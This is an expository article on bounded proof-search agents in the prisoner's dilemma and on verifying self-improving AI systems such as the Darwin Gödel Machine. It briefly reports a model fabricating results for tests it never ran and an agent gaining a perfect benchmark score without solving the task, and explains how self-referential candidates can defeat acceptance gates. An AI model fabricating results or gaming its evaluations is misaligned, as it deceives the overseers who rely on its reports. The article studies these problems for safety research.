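The programs can have different code and different budgets. Critch considers any two programs that each cooperate if they find a proof that the other cooperates, and that allow longer proofs when the opponent's source code is longer. They need the extra length because a proof about an opponent with budget n has to mention n, and writing out an enormous n could use up a smaller budget. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with its length, 7ℓ² extra symbols are enough for an opponent with ℓ characters of code. Two such programs cooperate whenever both budgets exceed some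 threshold.

Critch and colleagues extend the result to programs that act at random. Their variant cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

The search is still impractical. The programs in the 2022 paper try every string of characters in alphabetical order, and 100 printable characters give 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But the right proof depends on how both programs are written, so their designers would need either a common format or a search method that can find the proof without one.

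### Ten open problems

Bounded Löb's theorem settles a match when a proof of the outcome would bring that outcome about. It doesn't help when one program's choice depends on the other's search *failing*. Three of the ten problems that Critch and colleagues left open are matches of this kind, and two of them involve new programs:

- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
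- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

Three of the problems concern matches between DupocBot and CupodBot, CupodBot and CIMCIC, and DupocBot and DIMCID. A fourth is whether PrudentBot has a version with a budget. The others include finding a form of GL that keeps track of proof lengths, getting two DupocBots to find their proof on an ordinary computer, and designing a similar agent for a game with three actions.

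Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, the first defects and the second cooperates, but they point out that the obvious argument for this isn't quite valid. The argument is that the programs are mirror images, so they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. The problem is that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in a program doesn't exchange them in the proof system. A proof that a program cooperates might therefore be a few symbols shorter than the corresponding proof that its mirror image defects, and that difference can determine whether a proof is within the length limit.

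### A proof system that treats both actions alike

Duclaux and colleagues remove this difficulty by choosing a specific proof system, whereas Critch's theorem covers any system that meets his assumptions. Their system is PA with two extra constants that stand for the actions, and an action axiom under which one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, with every symbol counted equally.

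Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in this system gives a valid proof, of the same length, of the mirrored sentence. This works because PA's own axioms don't mention the constants, the rules of logic apply to both alike, and the action axiom becomes its mirror image, which is also an axiom. An ordinary numeral for a program's code would stay the same in the exchange, so Duclaux and colleagues name each program by a term that contains the action constants. The exchange then turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

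In their match, DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) search for proofs of mirror-image sentences, so either both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because CupodBot would then defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. So both searches fail, and DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates, as they do with unlimited searches.

The argument doesn't use Löb's theorem or require k to be large, so the result holds for every budget, as long as both programs have the same one.

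The action axiom proves nothing new about numbers, since every model of PA satisfies it under either reading of the constants, but the argument depends on it because the two lengths must match exactly. Suppose a designer represents "cooperate" by 0 and "defect" by 1, as most programmers would. If the shortest proof that CupodBot cooperates had k symbols and the mirrored sentence needed k + 3, DupocBot would find its proof while CupodBot found none, and both would cooperate. If the difference went the other way, both could defect. Soundness alone excludes neither outcome. Duclaux and colleagues accordingly claim to have settled the problem only for their own system, and it remains open for systems that treat the two actions differently.

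### The cost of checking

Their other results don't depend on this symmetry. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of a proof check inside the system grows linearly with the length of the proof being checked. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove that if a sentence has a proof of length ℓ in their system, the system has a proof of this fact whose length is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. They also don't use abbreviations.

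A polynomial bound of degree 16 is much weaker than a linear one, but it is enough for the theorem. The argument only requires checking proofs whose length is some power of lg k, and any fixed power of lg k is smaller than k once k is large enough.

However, "eventually" may mean a very large k. In the most favourable case, the proof checked at line 3 has only lg k symbols and every constant is 1. The bound is then (lg k)¹⁶, which drops below k only when k reaches about 2¹⁰⁸, or 3 × 10³². No computer could store a proof of that length. Checking may take much less computation than the bound allows, but this argument does not show that two DupocBots cooperate at a budget that anyone could use.

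### An agent that always defects

Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, when k is large enough. Critch and colleagues give DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and answer that both cooperate. Their answer seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects and DIMCID defects only if it proves that its own cooperation would lead to defection.

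Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is equivalent to "p or q". Adding a few symbols to any proof of p gives a proof of "p or q". So if p has a proof of at most, say, k/2 symbols, DIMCID finds a proof of "p or q" within its limit of k symbols and defects, which makes p true. Bounded Löb's theorem then implies that DIMCID defects, whatever its opponent does.

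The proof that "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is the same kind of spurious proof that made an agent take $5 instead of $10. The statement is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. Since DIMCID always defects, DupocBot can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect, which answers one of the open problems.

### Checking the results in Lean

A wrong answer to an easy exercise was published, which is a good argument for checking such results by machine. Duclaux and colleagues formalised their system and all their results in Lean 4, in about 159,000 lines with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. About 96,000 of those lines prove the bound on the resources needed for checking. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, including each program paired with its copy. The formalisation determines the outcome for 69 pairs and shows how the outcome for the other nine depends on an open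 question.

Language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the code in about two months, while Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and theorem statements. Lean's kernel checks every step of the proofs, so their validity doesn't depend on who wrote them. But the kernel can't check whether the definitions capture what people mean by a program, a proof length or a match. Readers have to judge that by studying ten definitions, and they also have to trust an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

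The formalisation proves these outcomes without running the programs, because each search, though finite, is far too long to carry out.

### Proving that a search fails

In each of the nine undetermined pairs, the outcome depends on whether a program can prove that some search fails. This may be its opponent's search or, if the opponent first simulates how the program treats DefectBot, the program's own search in that simulation. When a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails, the shortest proof of that fact can be longer than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

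1. Suppose AntiBot finds such a proof. It then cooperates, so the system has proved something false. This is impossible, because the system is sound.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects.
3. "AntiBot defects against its copy" is thus true, but by step 1 it has no proof of at most k symbols.
4. A proof of at most k symbols that the search fails, and that AntiBot therefore defects, would be exactly the proof that step 3 rules out.

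AntiBot's sentence is a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, since it is equivalent to its own unprovability within k symbols. The system can still prove it by checking every string of up to k symbols and showing that none is a proof of it, but the resulting proof is longer than k symbols.

AntiBot shows that *some* failed searches have no proof of failure within the same budget. It leaves open which ones. Another program, CupodTrollBot, defects if it proves that its opponent is literally CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot its search fails, because the sentence is false, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate in return only if it can prove this within k symbols. Proving that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs is easy, but DupocBot has to prove that no proof of at most k symbols identifies them, and that would be false if the system were inconsistent. (If CupodTrollBot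 compared the two source codes directly instead of searching for a proof, this difficulty would disappear.)

### How long is a proof of bounded consistency?

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A proof of a contradiction can be extended by a few symbols to prove any short sentence. So if a search through all proofs of at most k symbols fails to find a proof of some short sentence, the system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than about k symbols. A proof that the search fails therefore yields a proof of Con(n), for n slightly below k. Duclaux and colleagues calculate that if DupocBot could find its proof about CupodTrollBot within k symbols, their system would prove Con(n) in slightly more than k symbols.

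Unlike the full consistency statement, Con(n) is provable for every particular n. Checking every string of up to n symbols proves it, but that proof's length is exponential in n. The truth formulas Trₙ in Artemov's selector allow a much shorter proof, because a proof of n symbols can't contain a formula of complexity greater than n. Duclaux and colleagues also cite Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák's lower bound, which shows that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0. If ε were 1/2, this would exclude only proofs shorter than 1,000 symbols when n is 1,000,000. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem.

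Several matches depend on whether a proof that a search fails fits within the budget.

| Match, for large k | If no such proof fits | If one fits |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot against CupodTrollBot | DupocBot defects, CupodTrollBot cooperates | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot against DupocBot | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot against its copy | both defect | both cooperate |

The game between CupodBot and CIMCIC involves two such proofs. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. If only CupodBot finds its proof, both defect. If neither does, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. These are the three outcomes that Critch and colleagues couldn't exclude, so this analysis reduces the problem to a question about proof lengths but doesn't solve it.

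The two PrudentBot rows qualify the answer to the fourth problem. Duclaux and colleagues construct a bounded PrudentBot, which searches for both of its proofs within k symbols. PrudentBot was attractive because it defects against CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but nobody knows whether the bounded version still cooperates with those two. If no proof of failure fits within k symbols, it behaves like the unlimited PrudentBot that ran its test in PA instead of PA+1.

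### Larger budgets

The unlimited PrudentBot avoided this problem by using a stronger theory for its test. Duclaux and colleagues observe that an agent with a budget can't move to a stronger system, only to a larger budget. A larger budget should be enough for PrudentBot. Suppose it keeps the budget k for its first search but uses a budget K to test how its opponent treats DefectBot, where K is large enough to write out a check of every string of up to k symbols. If the opponent is DupocBot(k), there are two cases.

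- DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. The exhaustive check then proves that it fails, in at most K symbols.
- The search succeeds. The system is then inconsistent, and it proves anything in a few more symbols.

Some proof of at most K symbols shows that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot's test succeeds. The same argument works for every k, so there is a short proof that the test succeeds, provided PrudentBot's code gives K as a short formula in k. DupocBot can use that short proof without writing out the exhaustive check. The rest of the match is then like a match between two DupocBots, and bounded Löb's theorem gives cooperation. However, PrudentBot has to search through proofs whose length is exponential in k.

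Unequal budgets also change the match between DupocBot and CupodBot. If DupocBot has the budget K and CupodBot has k, both programs cooperate once k is large. If CupodBot cooperates, its search has failed, and DupocBot can prove this by the exhaustive check, so DupocBot cooperates too. The only alternative is that both defect. For that, CupodBot would need a proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot's much longer search fails. This would give a proof of about the same length that the system has no contradiction of up to roughly K symbols. By Friedman and Pudlák's bound, such a proof has at least about K^ε symbols, which is more than k for large k because K is exponential in k.

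## Judging whether the logic describes a real machine

A proof budget makes an agent finite, but it is still an unusual kind of reasoner. The derivations assume four things about it:

- It believes all the consequences of its beliefs.
- It knows what it has proved.
- It uses one fixed theory, whose axioms a program can list.
- It acts only on proof.

The first two are the derivability conditions, with belief in place of provability. The third keeps the meaning of □ fixed throughout an argument. The fourth means that an agent doesn't build a successor it can't prove safe.

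### Which machines meet the assumptions

| Assumption | Theorem prover | Trained language model | System that edits its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes all consequences | yes, if "believes" means "has a proof of" | no | no |
| Knows what it has proved | yes | unreliably | keeps a record of test scores |
| One fixed theory | yes | no | no axioms, but usually a fixed test |
| Acts only on proof | yes, when it accepts a theorem | no | no, in recent systems |

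Theorem provers such as Lean 4 and HOL4 fit the logic closely. The statements provable in such a system include all their own consequences, but the statements proved *so far* may not, because someone may have proved p and p → q without combining them to prove q. Löb's theorem also has a version for limited proof searches, which makes this gap less important.

Language models fail the first assumption partly because of how they are built. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2023 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that a single pass through a transformer, the usual design of these models, is limited to problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. A model can go further by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but it then follows only the chains of inference it happens to write down.

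The evidence on whether models know their own conclusions is mixed. According to the same review, Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict that behaviour. Song and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models predicted their own grammatical judgements no better than a similar model could. Models can also make false claims about their own work. In one set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes responded to very long inputs by writing out results for tests it had never run. Similarly, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that a proof exists when there is none.

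A language model has no list of axioms either. If we treat everything it would assert as its theory, that theory contains contradictions, and every statement follows from them. Löb's theorem therefore puts no useful limit on a language model acting alone. It does apply if the model may act only after a theorem prover has accepted a proof. The assumptions then need to hold only for the prover, because the model makes proposals and the prover decides on them.

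### From proofs to test results

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, a rewrite can also replace the code that searches for proofs. The proof must therefore cover everything the new code will do, including its later rewrites.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a limitation of this design that is unrelated to self-trust. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program p with program q is then an improvement if q outputs 1 and p never does. A program can go through all proofs and list every improvement that a given theory proves. But no program can list all the true improvements, because the list would include every program that never outputs 1, which would solve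 the halting problem. The machine must therefore miss infinitely many improvements, since if it missed only finitely many, adding them by hand would complete the list.

Recent systems mostly use tests instead of proofs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that edits its own Python code and measures the result on programming tasks.

1. The archive starts with one agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. The model itself never changes.
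2. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
3. A separate reasoning model reads the parent's log of a failed task and proposes a general improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks, then on about 50 more if it does well, and tests the strongest agents on 200. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive.

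*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) gives the formula for step 2. An agent with score s and c children has weight σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1. One that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the weaker agent.

A child doesn't have to outscore its parent to enter the archive. Its score affects only how often it becomes a parent later. The agents can't edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive.

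After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains carried over to a different underlying model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's score.

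The scores reported for later systems are higher but hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that the 50.0% comes from a staged subset of SWE-bench. It also cites a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues that reached 78.3%, but with a different model and on 60 tasks.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor meant to come closer to Schmidhuber's ideal. It rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, not by the agent's own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, knowing this value exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But in practice the system can only estimate the value, and knowing it exactly would mean that the problem of trusting an agent's descendants was already solved.

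### What drove the improvement?

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, claims that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. A researcher named He tested part of this idea using the project's public logs. The system usually chose at random which of the parent agent's failures to show, which made it possible to check whether an edit repaired that failure more often than the parent's other failures.

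Showing the editor a particular failure did not measurably make its edit more likely to repair that failure. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the failure that prompted them, while 16.4 would be expected if the choice of failure made no difference. The test had a probability of 0.89 of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points. A typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

He then simulated the three SWE-bench runs with edits that do as much harm as good on average, and let selection do the rest.

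| SWE-bench run | Mean change per edit, in points | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 | 50% | 51% |
| Original agent makes every edit | −0.7 | 39% | 44% |
| No archive | +0.1 | 23% | 24% |

Selection among aimless edits is therefore enough to explain the rise, but this doesn't prove that selection caused it, because the simulation takes its settings from the same runs. He's first test would also miss an edit that repaired every kind of failure equally well. In separate experiments with small models, He found that relevant feedback can raise the repair rate, by 20 percentage points for one model. Agents that edited themselves also produced working children more often than the original agent did when it edited its descendants. But He found no sign that better agents made better edits.

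The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise in this system because no agent has to trust its successor's reasoning. The benchmark checks each child after the parent has built it, much as a proof checker checks a finished proof. If He's explanation is right, the parents don't even need to understand their own failures.

The results then depend on the benchmark. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw one agent get a perfect score without solving the problem, and such cases were more common when agents could read the scoring code. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed test also stops being informative once agents do well on it. Its system improves the evaluators along with the agents, but accepts a new evaluator only after checking it against known correct answers. Those answers have to come from outside the evaluators, for the same reason that a proof checker can't simply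 approve its own replacement.

### A candidate that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues show that self-reference can defeat a test as well as a proof system. They use the word "gate" for any procedure that always reaches a decision to accept or reject a change, such as a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. An ideal gate would accept every improvement and nothing else.

Let p be a program that outputs 0, and score programs as before. We want a candidate q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then does the opposite of what the gate predicts.

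| Gate's decision | q's output | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| accepts q | 0 | it accepted a change that is no improvement |
| rejects q | 1 | it rejected a real improvement |

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects q. The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. For any mechanical method f of turning one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. Here, f(e) is the program that runs the gate on p and e, outputs 0 if the gate accepts, and outputs 1 if it rejects. The candidate q in the table is the program the theorem gives for this f, so q behaves exactly as f(q) does.

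Kleene's theorem does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. Löb's theorem also needs the derivability conditions, but this argument doesn't use provability. It needs only a gate that always decides and a candidate that can run the gate, so a machine can fail all four assumptions at the start of this section and still have this problem. Unlike the sentence in Löb's proof, the candidate makes the gate's verdict false, as AntiBot did with proofs about itself.

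Weakening the requirement doesn't help. Suppose a search program only has to return one improvement on p whenever the list of proposals contains one, and it can read the code that generates the list. The generator can offer one candidate that outputs 0 if the search picks it and 1 otherwise, and fill the rest of the list with copies of p. If the search picks the candidate, it has returned a program no better than p, and if it doesn't, it has missed an improvement.

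Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either. If it errs with probability at most 1/3, an ordinary program could try all the gate's possible coin tosses and return the more likely verdict, and that program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate secret may stop a proposer from building q, but q still exists.

Moser and colleagues claim no new mathematics. They say the result for a gate that judges one candidate at a time is close to Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. It is also a worst-case result. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything, but no gate can always avoid both errors.

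Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses Rice's theorem to argue that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. But a theorem about all possible rewrites leaves open whether a system could limit itself to rewrites it can verify.

### Limited tests and gradual losses

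The problem disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, T. The gate can then run each of a limited number of candidates for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this search never gets the limited score wrong. A candidate that runs the whole search inside itself needs more than T steps, so it scores 0 and can't make the gate choose wrongly.

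However, the limited score may not be the one that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true score. Suppose there are six tasks, and the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to count. Each update makes the program fast on one more task but makes it fail another.

| Update | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Measured score | True score |
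|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No program in this series runs the gate or tries to deceive it. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time. They don't know how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to that schedule.

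The Darwin Gödel Machine has time limits too, so it could lose ability in this way. The results on other models and benchmarks are evidence that it didn't, at least for coding. They don't show whether the agents got worse at something nobody measured.

### Approximate trust and self-knowledge

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Kleene's recursion theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for at most T steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly. If f_T is the simulation, V the evaluation and M the modification, the theorem gives a program ω that behaves like the program M(V(f_T(ω))). T has to be finite, because otherwise the simulation might never end and the theorem wouldn't apply.

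Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it has this kind of access to its own workings, which they call introspection. The idea comes from John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines. They conclude that current language models have only fragments of the required self-knowledge. For example, a model can't inspect all its own weights, and an agent that rewrites the code around a model leaves the model unchanged.

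The paper handles the Löbian obstacle by requiring only "approximate successor trust" over the same T steps. A parent can establish this trust by simulating the successor, without any reflection principle, but the result covers only the simulated steps. The six-task example shows how a decline can pass a long series of such checks.

They also trace the obstacle to a missing self-model: "Self-trust fails because the system cannot certify its own future reasoning." A better self-model wouldn't fix this, because even a parent with its successor's complete program can't infer from it that whatever the successor proves is true.

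The conjecture also does not yet have empirical support. Simulations by He show an improvement from 20% to about 50% with no self-knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang could fairly reply that this improvement depended on an outside benchmark and might not last, but nobody has yet built a system above the proposed threshold for comparison.

One of their formal results is more useful to a designer. A program of their kind can become any other program through a series of edits, so no safety rule in its own code is guaranteed to survive. They conclude that the rule has to be enforced from outside the program, by something it can't rewrite.

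### Does a practical system need such proofs?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues, whose system improved without proving anything, object that proving that most changes are beneficial is "impossible in practice". A new testing tool may help one language model and confuse another, and they see no way to tell which will happen without trying it.

Critics who know program verification object instead that Löb's theorem rarely gets in the way of their proofs about software, because a designer can choose successors that are easy to verify. To check a new valve controller for a tank, for example, one can divide the tank's possible states into a few hundred regions and list every move between regions that the controller might cause, including any that can't be ruled out. If no sequence of moves leads to an overflow, the controller is safe, and a program can always complete this check. If the new controller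 differs from the old one only in using a faster sorting routine, it is enough to prove that both routines give the same output. Neither proof requires the parent to trust its own theory.

Defenders of the research reply that these methods work only when the parent knows how the successor operates, and nobody today can inspect the millionth version of a program. The natural argument for trusting that version is that the version before it built it, and each version approves only safe successors. Programmers already reason this way about the first machine, but the Löbian obstacle stops the machine from reasoning this way about its successors. On this view, when a simple model fails here, it reveals a gap in the argument itself, and a designer would otherwise take that argument for granted.

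The other disagreement is about how much confidence self-modification requires. If a system makes a billion changes to itself, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, we would expect a thousand corruptions. For a 99% chance of none, each change could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 100 billion. Defenders doubt that anything short of formal proof could be so reliable.

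Critics answer that people trust their own future reasoning without running into Löb's theorem, so some other kind of reasoning must be possible. Defenders accept that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but they don't think it would stay reliable over a billion changes. Proof can rule out an error in the reasoning, but if the designers wrote down the wrong goal, all billion proofs could be valid and the system would still do harm.

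The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that the critics are right about what it takes to raise a benchmark score. But its designers ran it in an isolated environment, limited what it could change and monitored the results, so they didn't need a guarantee about future agents. Running such a system unattended would require one, and the current agents' scores can't provide it.
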